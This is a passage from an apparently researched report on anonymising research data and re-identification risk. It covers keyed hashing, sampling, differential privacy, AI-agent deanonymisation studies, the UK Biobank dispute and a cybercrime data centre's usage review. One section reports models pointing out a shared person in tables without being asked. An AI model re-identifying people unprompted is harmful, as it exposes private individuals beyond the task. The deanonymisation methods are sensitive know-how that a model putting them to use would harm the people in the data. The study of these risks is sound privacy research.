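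Prefix-preserving anonymisation keeps that information. If two real addresses agree in exactly their first 24 binary digits, their replacements also agree in exactly the first 24, and the same holds for any other number of digits. The method goes through an address one binary digit at a time and uses a keyed function of the real digits before it to decide whether to keep or flip each digit. Two addresses therefore get the same flips up to and including the first digit where they differ, so their replacements first differ at that digit too. After that, their flips are unrelated.

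For example, 192.0.2.10 and 192.0.2.77 might become 87.140.9.201 and 87.140.9.150. An outsider without the key can't calculate the real addresses but can see that the machines are neighbours. If the outsider learns that the first address is really 192.0.2.10, perhaps by sending that machine some distinctive traffic while the repository was recording, they know that every replacement beginning with 87.140.9 stands for a real address beginning with 192.0.2. The two addresses agree in their first 25 binary digits and differ in the 26th, so the outsider can also work out 26 digits of the second address, which leaves only 64 possibilities. If a small company owns the block, the outsider can tell who employs the machine's user without narrowing the address down further.

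The method preserves how full each block of addresses is, so even an intruder who knows none of the original addresses can compare the pattern with what is publicly known about real networks. The method suits data shared with researchers under an agreement better than data on a public website.

### A different pseudonym for each project

A repository can also limit what people learn by combining its releases. UK Biobank's *data linkage / guidance notes* (2012) use the example of a participant called Mr Smith, who gets a new random code for each research project. Everyone working on a project sees the same code for him.

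UK Biobank's *Managed Informatics Platform for Research Access to Data* (2020), the specification for its research platform, describes how a shared computer system can give each project its own participant codes. The platform holds one master copy with its own set of codes, which researchers never see. When a project opens, the platform fetches a table that translates the master codes into the project's codes. In one example, person 5428876 in the master copy becomes 4309361 in the project. The platform also has to change the codes in the names of individual files, and DNAnexus describes doing the same inside the headers of some genetic files. One overlooked file with the master codes could undo the separation. Distinct codes can also help trace a leaked copy to a project.

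Giving participants a different code in each project prevents researchers from linking their records by code alone. UK Biobank concluded in 2012 that researchers therefore could not link two projects' data, because they could not know that two codes referred to the same person. But if both projects received a participant's birth month, weight and blood measurements, the values will usually be identical, since they come from the same master copy. Someone with both files could sort them by those columns and probably match many of the rows.

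UK Biobank's *3rd party resources / treatment of common participants* (2023) describes a similar problem with people who have also joined another study that keeps its participants' names. It says that a relatively small number of health and genetic fields would let the other study link their records and re-identify them. Genetic data make matching especially easy. UK Biobank's *guidance note / de-duplication of common participants* (2023) says that standard programs such as PLINK and KING can find people who appear in two datasets, and their relatives. UK Biobank allows researchers to use these programs to avoid counting anyone twice, provided that the output is only a list of codes to remove.

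Researchers also promise not to use the matches to identify anyone. But the EDPB says contract terms should only complement technical measures, since the parties can change or ignore the terms.

Separate codes work better when the releases have little else in common. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) gives the example of participants' locations, which UK Biobank normally releases only as areas such as one-kilometre squares. Some researchers need more precise locations, for instance to estimate exposure to pollution. UK Biobank can release those in a separate project with its own codes, so that nobody can link them to the main health data. It then combines some of the resulting pollution figures so that no row is unique, and adds them to the main collection.

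### One matching record in a sample

Releasing only a sample of a dataset leaves an intruder unsure whether a matching record belongs to the person they are looking for. Suppose the intruder knows a person's age, town and date of operation, and finds exactly one record in the sample that fits. The record might be that person's, or it might belong to someone similar because the person isn't in the sample.

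The answer depends on how unusual the target is. Let λ (lambda) be the expected number of other people in the population who share the known facts, and let q be each person's independent chance of being in the released sample. A count of this kind is usually modelled with a Poisson distribution, in which case the number of other matching people in the sample is also Poisson, with mean qλ. The chance that the sample contains none of them is e^(−qλ), and the chance that it contains exactly one is qλ × e^(−qλ).

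A search can then produce exactly one match in two ways:

- The target is in the sample and no other matching person is, with probability q × e^(−qλ).
- The target is not in the sample and exactly one other matching person is, with probability (1 − q) × qλ × e^(−qλ).

The chance that the match is the target is the first probability divided by the sum of both. The factor q × e^(−qλ) cancels, which leaves

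chance that the match is the target = 1 / (1 + (1 − q)λ).

With a 1% sample, this is about 0.91 when λ is 0.1 and about 0.09 when λ is 10.

| Expected number of similar people (λ) | 1% sample | 10% sample | 50% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Sampling a hundredth of the population instead of half barely helps the unusual person in the top row. However small the sample, the chance never falls below 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 when λ is 0.1. People with many lookalikes are fairly safe from a confident match even in a large sample.

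An intruder can reduce λ quickly by learning more facts about the target. Suppose that each fact is true of one person in a hundred, in a population of 10 million, and that the facts are independent. With three facts λ is 10, and with four it is 0.1. In a 1% sample, the fourth fact therefore raises the chance that a single match is correct from 9% to 91%. Real facts are often correlated, since people with diabetes tend to take the same drugs, so an intruder would usually need more than four. But a stable pseudonym can link dozens of hospital visits, each of which adds facts.

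Sampling still lowers the chance that the target is in the file. With a 1% sample, an intruder looking for one unusual person finds nothing about 99% of the time. This protects against a jealous ex-partner, but much less against somebody who would be happy to identify anyone. If that person had details of 100,000 people with a λ of 0.1, they could expect about 1,100 single matches, of which about 1,000 would be correct. Under the EDPB draft, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for everyone in it, so a sample that protects most people but exposes the unusual ones doesn't qualify.

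Counting unique records in the released file can also be misleading. Someone with a λ of 10 has about a 90% chance of being the only matching person in a 1% sample that includes them. In a file of the whole population, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000. The EDPB's test for isolated records uses only the released data, so a detailed sample will usually fail it. Failing isn't conclusive under the draft, because the repository can then analyse whether anyone could really be identified.

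### When sampling stops helping

The calculation assumes that the intruder doesn't know whether the target is in the sample. If they do know, and the records are accurate, a single match must be the target, however small the sampling fraction. UK Biobank has 500,000 participants in a country of nearly 70 million, so its sampling fraction is below 1%, but an intruder can learn who took part because volunteers tell their families and post about it online. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that a journalist found one willing volunteer's hospital diagnoses using a month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

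For the same reason, a repository should be careful about assuming that participation is secret. In one EDPB example, a research institute decides that nobody likely to obtain its table would know which patients were in it. The EDPB accepts this argument for that table but says that it depends on the context and needs careful reasoning. The same argument would be hard to make for a survey of one company's staff, since most colleagues would know who had taken part.

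Protection also depends on whether the repository samples people or records, and sampling records gives the heaviest users almost none. Someone with 500 chatbot conversations has a 1% chance of appearing in a 1% sample of users, but a 99.3% chance of appearing at least once in a 1% sample of conversations. On average, five of their conversations will be in that second sample, and a stable pseudonym would link them.

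### Differential privacy

Both hashing and sampling rely on guesses about what an intruder knows. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that doesn't, and it applies to the procedure that produces a release. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a certain person's data and the other doesn't. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

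P(the result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the result from D′ is in S).

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can affect the results, so a smaller value means stronger protection. When ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with someone's data as without it. An intruder who starts out 50% sure that the person is in the dataset can become at most 73% sure, even if the intruder already has everybody else's records.

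Procedures achieve this by adding random noise. One patient can change the number of patients with diabetes by at most one, so a hospital can publish that number with noise averaging 1/ε in size, or about one patient when ε is 1. Under the simplest accounting, the ε values of separate releases add up, so a hospital that wanted to publish a hundred overlapping counts with a total ε of 1 would have to add noise averaging 100 patients to each. That much noise would make little difference to a national total, but it would make figures for a clinic with 40 patients useless.

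The EDPB draft describes a similar comparison, in which a repository anonymises the dataset with and without John Smith's data to check whether an inference about him comes from those data. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from the population at large. Researchers can still learn general facts this way. For example, a bank might discover from old records that people with certain characteristics rarely repay their loans, and refuse a new applicant who has them. The refusal may hurt the applicant, but the old records contained nothing about them to leak. The EDPB's comparison concerns a particular inference, while differential privacy limits every possible result at once.

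Random sampling can strengthen the guarantee. If a repository draws a secret sample and runs an ε-differentially private procedure on it, the whole process satisfies the definition with a smaller value,

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

To prove this, let P0 be the probability of any given set of results when the target is not in the sample, and P1 the probability when the target is. The guarantee says that P1 is at most e^ε × P0. If the target is in the full dataset, they enter the sample with probability q, so the overall probability is (1 − q)P0 + qP1. This is at most (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) × P0, and P0 is also the probability when the target is not in the dataset at all. The logarithm of that factor is ε′, and the comparison in the other direction has the same limit.

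With a 1% sample and an ε of 1, ε′ is about 0.017, so the intruder who started at 50% could become at most about 50.4% sure that the target was in the full dataset.

The result holds only if the repository chooses people at random and independently, and does not reveal whom it chose. It must also sample people rather than single conversations, because a guarantee that covers one conversation gives much weaker protection to a user with 500. Reusing a sample also weakens the protection a great deal. If ten procedures each have an ε of 1 and each runs on a fresh 1% sample, the total ε′ is about 0.17. If all ten run on the same sample, their ε values add up to 10 before the formula applies, and ε′ is about 5.4.

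Sampling without noise gives no such guarantee. If a repository publishes a raw 1% sample, the target's exact record has a 1% chance of appearing if they are in the full dataset and no chance if they aren't. No multiple of zero reaches 1%, so no finite ε satisfies the definition. A looser version of differential privacy allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability, written δ (delta). A raw 1% sample would need a δ of at least 1%, but practitioners normally want δ to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. For a dataset of a million people, the sample would contain about 10,000 unprotected records.

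A repository that sends out ordinary participant-level files therefore can't use the amplification result to defend them, even if it sampled the participants perfectly. It could apply the result to noisy tables, artificial records or model training, but each of these reduces accuracy, as in the trial of artificial educational records that Ito and colleagues cite. UK Biobank's oversight committee complained that existing work on re-identification risk lacked "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour", and it has recommended outside research into differential privacy and other ways to reduce that risk.

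### Free text

All these methods work best when the identifying details are in separate columns. In a doctor's note, a forum post or a conversation with a chatbot, they can be anywhere in the text. Even if a hospital replaces a patient's number with a keyed hash and destroys the key, the doctor's note might still mention that the patient is the only vet on a small island and broke her pelvis falling off a horse.

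Forum members also address and quote each other, so replacing the username on each post with a code does little if the replies still use the old name. The repository has to find every mention, including nicknames and misspellings, and use the same code for each person throughout so that researchers can follow the conversation. Software can do much of this, but small error rates add up. If a program has an independent 1% chance of missing each identifying detail, it would leave at least one in about 18% of notes that contain twenty.

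A long passage is also probably unique to its author, so λ is close to zero for an intruder who has seen it elsewhere. The sampling formula then gives a chance of nearly 1 that a match is the right person, whatever the sampling fraction. If the original post is still on a public website, an ordinary search may find it along with the username. Project-specific pseudonyms fail in the same way, because anyone with two releases can link the pseudonyms through identical text.

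Text often describes people who never used the service. Someone who asks a chatbot how to help a sister with a drinking problem reveals the sister's problem too. She isn't on the list of users, so the repository can't exclude her by sampling users. User-level differential privacy limits what one user's conversations can reveal, but it protects the sister less if several relatives have written about her.

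The EDPB expects developments in AI, especially AI agents, to make re-identification easier, partly by reducing the time needed to gather and combine public information. This probably affects free text more than tables, because checking every clue in thousands of notes used to take a lot of human reading. A reference to a local football injury may have been safe when nobody would bother to search old match reports, but an agent can do that for every note in the file.

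UK Biobank does not release unedited free text from health records, and it withholds codes for rare occupations. Withholding the text is safer than trying to clean half a million people's notes, but researchers lose anything the doctor wrote down that nobody entered as a code.

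## What re-identification experiments found

Experimenters measure re-identification by giving an attacker particular facts and tools, then counting how often the attacker identifies people correctly. Published success rates range from about 3% to 99%, largely because experimenters gave attackers very different amounts of help.

### Search logs, film ratings and taxi licences

In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search histories of hundreds of thousands of users, with a number in place of each username. Reporters at the New York Times traced one history to a woman in Georgia, who confirmed that the searches were hers. This didn't show how many other users could be identified.

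Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, re-examined the AOL logs using an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and act on what it finds. They removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, then picked 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named 10 people whom the researchers could match to public records. The team chose histories rich in clues, so this one-in-four rate can't be generalised to all AOL users. A match to public records is also weaker evidence than confirmation from the person.

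Netflix released its subscribers' film ratings for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched the ratings with the Internet Movie Database and published their method in 2008. The method assumes that an intruder knows a few films the target rated, and roughly when. A program scores every record by how well it fits those facts, giving more weight to obscure films, and accepts the best record only if it scores well above the runner-up. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues note in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that such early work on real data relied on manual checks or guesswork, because the researchers had no list of correct answers.

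Ko and colleagues repeated the matching step in a setting where they did know the correct matches. They drew 1,000 Netflix users at random, took a few ratings from one user's record, changed about half of them by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. The attacker then had to find the original record.

| Ratings the attacker knew | 2008 method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
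| 8 | 98–99% | 99% | 97% |
| 6 | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| 4 | 91–92% | 95% | 97% |
| 2 | 56–60% | 79% | 53% |

The language models needed only general instructions in English, while the older method needed an expert to design it and set its tolerances. But the experiment was easier than a real attack. The right record was always among the 1,000, whereas Netflix had released nearly half a million records, and the attacker's facts came from the record itself instead of from gossip or another website.

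In 2014 a software engineer, Vijay Pandurangan, decoded the drivers' licence numbers and cab numbers in New York's taxi records. The city had replaced them with plain hashes, so he hashed every possible number and looked for the results among the published hashes. A match confirmed that he had the right number, and he didn't need to know anything about anyone's habits. Passengers were better protected than drivers, because an intruder had to know where and when somebody had taken a cab.

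### Estimating who is unique

In 2019 Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye published a statistical model that uses a sample to estimate who is unique in the whole population. It learns from the sample how common each attribute is and which attributes tend to occur together, then calculates the probability p that a random person has a given combination. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else shares the target's combination is

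(1 − p)^(n − 1).

"Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models" (2019) estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The paper's model estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person shares a record's attributes, then uses it to calculate the chance that nobody else in the population does. If that probability is one in 100 million and the population is 10 million, the chance that the record is unique is about 90%. The researchers tested the model on census and survey data in which they could count the unique people directly.

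Lermen and colleagues cite older estimates that the combination of postcode, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of Americans, and that four places and times single out 95% of people in mobile phone records. All these figures show how many people an intruder with the right facts could single out, but not how often an intruder could get 15 accurate facts about a named person.

### One volunteer's hospital record

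In March 2026 the Guardian tested whether a volunteer could be identified in a UK Biobank file that researchers had accidentally put online. The file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health. A reporter found one volunteer's record using her month and year of birth and a major operation she had had.

A rough calculation shows why so few details were enough to identify someone. UK Biobank's participants were aged 40 to 69 when they joined, so about 1,000 people in a file of that size would share any one month and year of birth. If one in 50 of them had the same operation at some point in a ten-year period, 20 people would fit. If the intruder also knows the month of the operation, the expected number of other people who fit is below 0.2.

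### Four attempts on the same interviews

Interview transcripts have no columns to match against other records, so until recently an intruder had to read them and follow up clues by hand. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals, including 125 scientists, told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed names and some other details. At least four teams have since tried to identify the interviewees.

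In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used one model to find transcripts in which 24 scientists discussed published work, and a second model to search the web for the publications. The second model rated seven matches as "very high" confidence. Li compared each with the transcript and accepted six. Some of these were dissertations, which have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows down who was speaking. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

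In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran the widest search, which covered all 1,250 interviews. They generally accepted a name only if the model gave it in at least three of four runs.

| Team | Interviews searched | Matches accepted | How the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned publications | 6 | Compared transcripts and publications by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 of the 11 named | Compared transcripts and academic profiles by hand |
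| Ko and colleagues | The scientists' interviews | 6 | Looked for supporting public evidence |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | Repeated the search |

The nine matches that Lermen and colleagues accepted are 27% of the interviews they searched but 7% of the 125 scientists. Wen and Li's 43 matches are 3.4% of the whole collection. No team had a list of the participants, so none could be sure of its error rate. Repeating a search removes lucky guesses, but a model that misreads a clue may misread it the same way every time. The count could also be too low, because the rule discards people whom the model identified only once or twice.

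Li reported the problem to Anthropic a day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Its interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some participants may have taken that as a promise of anonymity.

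### Tests with known answers

Researchers need targets whose names they already know to measure errors properly. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67% recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (90% precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

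They also ran a larger test without web search, matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised each account, and a program picked the 100 summaries most similar to each LinkedIn profile. A second model chose one of those accounts or none, and a third checked the choice. At 99% precision, this method found 45.1% of the accounts. An adaptation of the Netflix method, which compared lists of employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%.

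Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish a link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so they probably reveal more than someone who wants to stay anonymous. The researchers had much less success matching people's activity in different Reddit communities using only comments about films. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% for those with ten or more in common.

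Precision also depends on how many targets are in the pool at all. Let π be that share. Let r be the chance that the attacker correctly matches a target who is in the pool, w the chance of a wrong match for such a target, and f the chance of naming anyone for a target who isn't there. Then

precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f).

Suppose r is 50%, and w and f are both 5%. Precision is then 91% if every target is in the pool, 50% if one in ten is, and 9% if one in a hundred is. An attacker can raise precision by accepting only the most convincing matches, but will then find fewer people.

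Lermen and colleagues calculate that a version of their attack on Reddit accounts would still have about 9% recall at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. To achieve that, the attack would have to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the targets that have no match. They tested 5,000 accounts without a match, which is far too few to measure an error rate that low. Their results for pools where most targets have a match are much more reliable.

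Wen and Li used a different method to build a test set of people whose identities they knew. They took 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on a Reddit forum, collected facts from web pages those people had linked to, and had a model write a fictional interview for each person. They removed names from the interviews and blocked search results from the forum. The five best of 15 model set-ups identified 47–48% of the people. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, counting only the answers in which the model expressed high confidence raised the share that were correct from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker could therefore discard most wrong names without checking them.

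The difference between 48% here and 3.4% for the real interviews probably has a lot to do with who the people were. All 822 had a public presence, and journalists, filmmakers and company heads made up much of the sample. Even within this group, counting only confident answers, the models identified 51% of professors on average but 6% of actors, whose credits overlap with those of many colleagues. Wen and Li warn against reading their figures as rates for the population.

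Blocking web access or removing names gave only partial protection. Three models that anyone can download named 15–28% of the people without any search. On 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, software that masked names of people, places and organisations reduced average accuracy from 75% to 62%. Removing passages that a model had learned to recognise as revealing reduced accuracy to 35%. Replacing true details with false ones lowered accuracy about as much, but several models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors, and false details could also mislead honest researchers.

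### Chat logs

Linking a chat log to a person's other chats can be harmful even if whoever links them never learns the person's name. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a company that knows a user's earlier conversations could recognise anonymous later ones. The experiments used WildChat and SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' conversations with coding agents. A program turned each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, then looked for the earlier conversation whose numbers were closest to those of the anonymous one.

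The researchers set the program to make a false link for at most 10% of users who had no earlier conversations. At that setting, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of SWE-Chat users and up to about 10% of WildChat users. The SWE-Chat figure comes from only about 30 people. The WildChat result is better than chance, but if half the users were new, the program could link about as many people wrongly as correctly. Software that rewrote the text to disguise its author made little difference.

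Ko and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify people from their ChatGPT logs. They selected 30 sessions that touched on private matters from a set of 1,916, masked the direct identifiers and gave the masked sessions to the agent. The agent named one person, and the name was correct. The team could check this because the logs came from its own group, which had at most 12 possible users. For most of the other conversations, the agent could only narrow the user down to a broad group of people.

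An agent may also identify someone without being asked. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question about them. Depending on the kind of data, Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70–80% of cases and GPT-5 in 0–25%. An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude's average from 77% to 7% and slightly reduced task performance. PhysioNet's users promise not to "attempt" to identify anyone, and it's unclear whether an unrequested match by their software would count as an attempt.

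### The dispute over UK Biobank

After the Guardian's test, UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins, told participants that in 14 years of sharing data it had "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". Collins argued that the test wasn't a failure of the safeguards, because a match requires specific information from another source and this volunteer had chosen to provide it. UK Biobank's oversight committee makes a similar argument about genetic sequences. Each is practically unique, but the committee says an intruder would need a second copy with the person's name attached.

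Rocher and Morley reply in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that records with common demographic and health details are often unique, even in incomplete datasets. They also argue that UK Biobank applies the wrong test. Under the regulator's guidance, data are personal if someone could re-identify them with public resources and ordinary investigative techniques, whether or not anyone has done so.

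Their legal argument is stronger. The ICO's imagined intruder can question people who know the target, and a former partner or colleague may well remember a birthday and a major operation. Collins is right that the intruder needs outside information, but the ICO already assumes that the intruder will look for it. Uniqueness alone doesn't settle whether someone is identifiable, because the ICO asks how likely someone is to find that information.

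The lack of known cases, like the lack of allegations at IPUMS, is weak evidence that the risk is low, because misuse of a private copy is hard to notice. If 100 people had been identified and each case had a 1% chance of coming to light, there would still be a 37% chance that UK Biobank knew of none. No one knows how many people have tried, either. The record is better evidence against frequent blackmail or exposure in the press, which would have been hard to miss.

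The Guardian's test proves that someone who knows a few ordinary facts can find a participant's record, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often this would work. A method that worked on one participant in five would have a 20% chance of succeeding on its first try, and a volunteer with a distinctive medical history is easier to find than one who has rarely been to hospital. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a random group of consenting participants, a fixed rule about what the intruder may know, and some targets who aren't in the file, to count false matches.

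UK Biobank's oversight committee has complained about the lack of hard evidence and called for a statistical analysis that considers the latest AI models, rare diseases, remote postcodes and what participants post on social media. It wants other research collections to help commission the work.

Without measured rates, repositories often have to rely on judgement. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Jwa, 2026) reports experts' ratings of 34 kinds of brain-imaging data. The ratings suggest that between 38% and 67% of these kinds could be shared with minimal restrictions, given suitable safeguards. Such ratings help repositories decide which data need more protection, but the range is so wide that repositories still have to decide a lot themselves.

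### Agreements that forbid the tests

Most of the experiments above used data that anyone could download, and the Guardian used a leaked file. Researchers who get restricted data through a repository are best placed to measure its re-identification risk, but they may be unable to do so without breaking their agreements. PhysioNet bans users from identifying people, with no exception for tests, and UK Biobank limits institutions to their approved research.

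British criminal law is more lenient. The re-identification offence in the Data Protection Act 2018 has a defence for people who test de-identification in the public interest and promptly notify the ICO or the organisation responsible for the data. But this defence doesn't release researchers from a contract, so a researcher who meets its conditions could still lose access to the data, and the rest of the university might lose access too.

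Repositories could fix this by approving tests in advance, with rules on who may see the names and when to destroy them. UK Biobank could also ask participants to volunteer as targets, as one participant did for the Guardian. A repository that chooses its own testers might prefer lenient ones, so it would help if an outside body approved the method and the repository agreed beforehand to publish the result.

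## What usage records and surveys show, including on citation

A repository can learn what approved researchers do with its datasets by counting requests, looking for publications and asking its users. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which shares posts from criminal and extremist forums, did all three for its tenth anniversary in 2025.

### A repository reviews itself

Pankow and colleagues collected 203 publications connected with the Centre and checked each by hand to see whether it used the Centre's data. They also surveyed 44 users and held ten interview sessions with 12 people. The interviewees were the founding director, the current director, two researchers from inside the Centre, and eight outside professors and students.

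*A decade of data sharing* (2025) is the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's review of itself. According to the paper, Pankow did the work as an incoming PhD student, and Clayton, one of her co-authors, co-founded the Centre. The Centre is also looking for long-term funding, so it had a reason to want a good result, and interviewees who hoped for more data had a reason to be polite. These incentives are less likely to have biased the publication counts than the opinions, since a paper either uses the data or doesn't.

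The people missing from the survey probably matter more. They include applicants who gave up, applicants whose universities wouldn't sign, and researchers who read the requirements and never applied. Pankow and colleagues acknowledge that the first two groups are missing. They also suspect that many of the undelivered invitations had gone to junior researchers who had since changed jobs. Professors and lecturers made up 36% of the respondents.

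### Requests and publications

The 473 scholars under the Centre's agreements in 2025 worked at 109 institutions. Of the 203 publications, 131 used the Centre's data. Of those, 80 were on the Centre's own list of work by its current and former researchers, and the other 51 (39%) came from outside the Centre. The outside publications are good evidence that other people can use the data, but the total of 131 mostly reflects the Centre's own output.

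Pankow and colleagues describe the uptake as accelerating, which is hard to reconcile with their annual figures. Publications peaked at 18 in 2024. If all 131 publications appeared from 2017 onwards, when the annual figures start, the other eight years must have averaged about 14, and one of those years was incomplete. The figures look more like steady use, with a dip in 2021 and 2022, than acceleration.

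Requests far outnumber publications, especially for the less popular datasets:

| Dataset | Requests under agreements | Publications using it |
|---|---|---|
| CrimeBB (posts from crime forums) | 314 | 65 |
| ExtremeBB (posts from extremist forums) | 86 | 12 |
| CrimeCC (crime-related chat channels) | 84 | 5 |
| Emails (phishing and other scams) | 76 | 2 |

The difference arises partly because CrimeCC is fairly new and research takes years to publish, and partly because some work never reaches a journal. In the survey, 36% of respondents had used the data for theses or student projects and 24% for technical reports. Users also seem to request datasets speculatively. One respondent wanted a short description of each dataset before applying, and a master's student said her supervisor hadn't really known what the data contained.

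Speculative requests make the value of sharing hard to estimate. In *Valuing Cybersecurity Research Datasets*, Moore, Kenneally and colleagues (2019) studied IMPACT, a long-running platform for cybersecurity data. They examined more than 2,000 applicants' statements of why they wanted the data, and estimated the platform's financial value from the collection costs that applicants had avoided. This method is sensible for data that somebody would otherwise have gathered, but it gives too high a figure for applicants who were only curious or who opened the file and found it unsuitable.

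Unneeded downloads are also a security risk. Someone who takes four datasets and uses one has three unnecessary copies on their computer, any of which could leak. A public page with a description and a few invented sample records would prevent some of those downloads, and Pankow and colleagues recommend clearer summaries and examples.

### People who could not have collected the data

When survey respondents described in their own words how the data had affected their research, the most common answer was that it had made the research possible (13 mentions). This is plausible, even though people tend to be generous about a free resource. The forum collection goes back to 2002, and a student who starts today can't copy posts from a forum that has since closed. A psychology professor told the interviewers that new doctoral students had the data on practically their first day because the ethical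 approval was already in place. The review found six PhD theses that used the Centre's data.

The data also reach people outside computer science, who made up about half of the respondents and included criminologists, psychologists, economists and sociologists. Pankow and colleagues conclude that the users have become more varied since the Centre's previous survey in 2019. They may be right, but that survey had only 16 respondents, too few to show which disciplines users came from at the time.

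### Comparison with open datasets

Pankow and colleagues say that researchers use the Centre's data much more than most open datasets in computer security. They cite *Data to Infinity and Beyond* (Crowder, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which examined 948 papers with a new dataset as a main contribution, drawn from seven conferences. Only 287 of the papers said that their data were public, and the researchers could access the data for 265. For the 92 datasets whose papers had at least 20 citations, the researchers read the citing papers to see who had used the data. Nobody had reused 41% of these datasets, and the median for the rest was two reuses.

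CrimeBB's 65 publications are far above that. Even if outsiders wrote only 39% of them, the share for the Centre's data in general, that would be about 25. The comparison also favours the open datasets, because Crowder and colleagues looked for reuse only where the original paper was already well cited. But CrimeBB is the Centre's most successful product. The email collection, with two publications, is no more popular than a typical open dataset that somebody has reused.

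Access restrictions therefore don't prevent a dataset from being popular. Open datasets aren't always useful, either. Crowder and colleagues couldn't understand 16% of the open datasets even with the original paper, and three datasets went offline during their study. A repository that employs people to maintain its data can avoid much of this. CrimeBB is also the largest collection of its kind, so researchers have a reason to accept paperwork they might not tolerate for a dataset that was easier to replace.

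### Waiting for a licence and loading the database

Most users were happy with the application process, and 83.3% of those who rated the form were satisfied with it. Dissatisfaction was highest with the response time (23.1%) and the difficulty of finding the datasets (20%). A PhD student felt that the Centre had "forgotten" the application and sent a reminder. One of the Centre's own researchers said that some applicants waited a very long time. Pankow and colleagues point out that the applicant's university sometimes causes the delay, because its lawyers also have to approve the contract.

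The surveys measured how satisfied people were but not how many days they waited, so nobody can compare Cambridge's waiting times with PhysioNet's usual one to two weeks. Delay is awkward for the Centre because its founding director considers two-year-old cybercrime data much less useful than fresh data, which is why the Centre shares its data before analysing it. However, licensees receive new snapshots automatically, so a slow approval delays the start of a project but doesn't leave them with old data.

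After approval, 32% of respondents had trouble setting the data up. The Centre distributes its forum posts as database files, and users struggled with incompatible versions, analysis tools that couldn't read the data and missing documentation. A psychologist called the process confusing for anyone without a technical background. A master's student, whose university banned the database software from its server, converted everything to spreadsheets and lost some information. The founding director recalled users coming back after a week to ask "how do you load this?" The Centre responded with PostCog, its web search tool, but the four outside students who discussed it in interviews had all started their projects without knowing it existed.

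Users had reported the same trouble six years earlier. Pete and Chua (2019) emailed 65 of the Centre's users for *An Assessment of the Usability of Cybercrime Datasets*. Sixteen replied and nine finished the questionnaire. One respondent found access easy and fast, but then had to work out by trial and error which version of the database program the files needed. Most respondents were technically skilled, and Pete and Chua warn that less skilled users might have had more difficulty.

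The complaints about waiting are new. The Centre had many more licensees by 2025, so its staff may have more applications to deal with. The change could also be due to chance, because so few people answered in 2019. All 16 respondents had opened the data at least once, although the invitation also went to applicants who had never opened it. People who lost interest after a long wait were probably less likely to reply.

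### The work behind each approval

Merrett, Beckles and colleagues (2018), in *The Administrative Load of Sharing Sensitive Data*, explain why approvals are slow. They run the data repository at the University of Bristol, where a committee has to approve access to the most sensitive datasets. Their procedure has ten steps:

1. The applicant fills in a form.
2. Staff acknowledge it and set a target date 20 working days away.
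3. They check the applicant's employer, email address, ethical approval, funding and security policies, and keep dated screenshots as evidence.
4. The researcher responsible for the dataset comments on whether it suits the project.
5. Staff assemble a file for the committee, including a blank copy of the original study's consent form.
6. The committee meets or decides by email.
7. Staff send the decision, with a contract if it is favourable.
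8. Both universities sign.
9. The responsible researcher prepares the data.
10. Staff encrypt the data and send them, with the password in a separate message.

Small irregularities take up much of the time. One applicant's name had changed with their marital status, and the university's directory still had the old one. Other applicants weren't in a public directory at all. Bristol wants a named person in the applicant's contracts or legal office to sign, but one university insisted that a head of school sign instead, which Bristol had to approve internally. Some applications came from assistants who were never going to handle the data. The 20-day period also restarts whenever the applicant supplies new information, so an application can take months and still meet the target.

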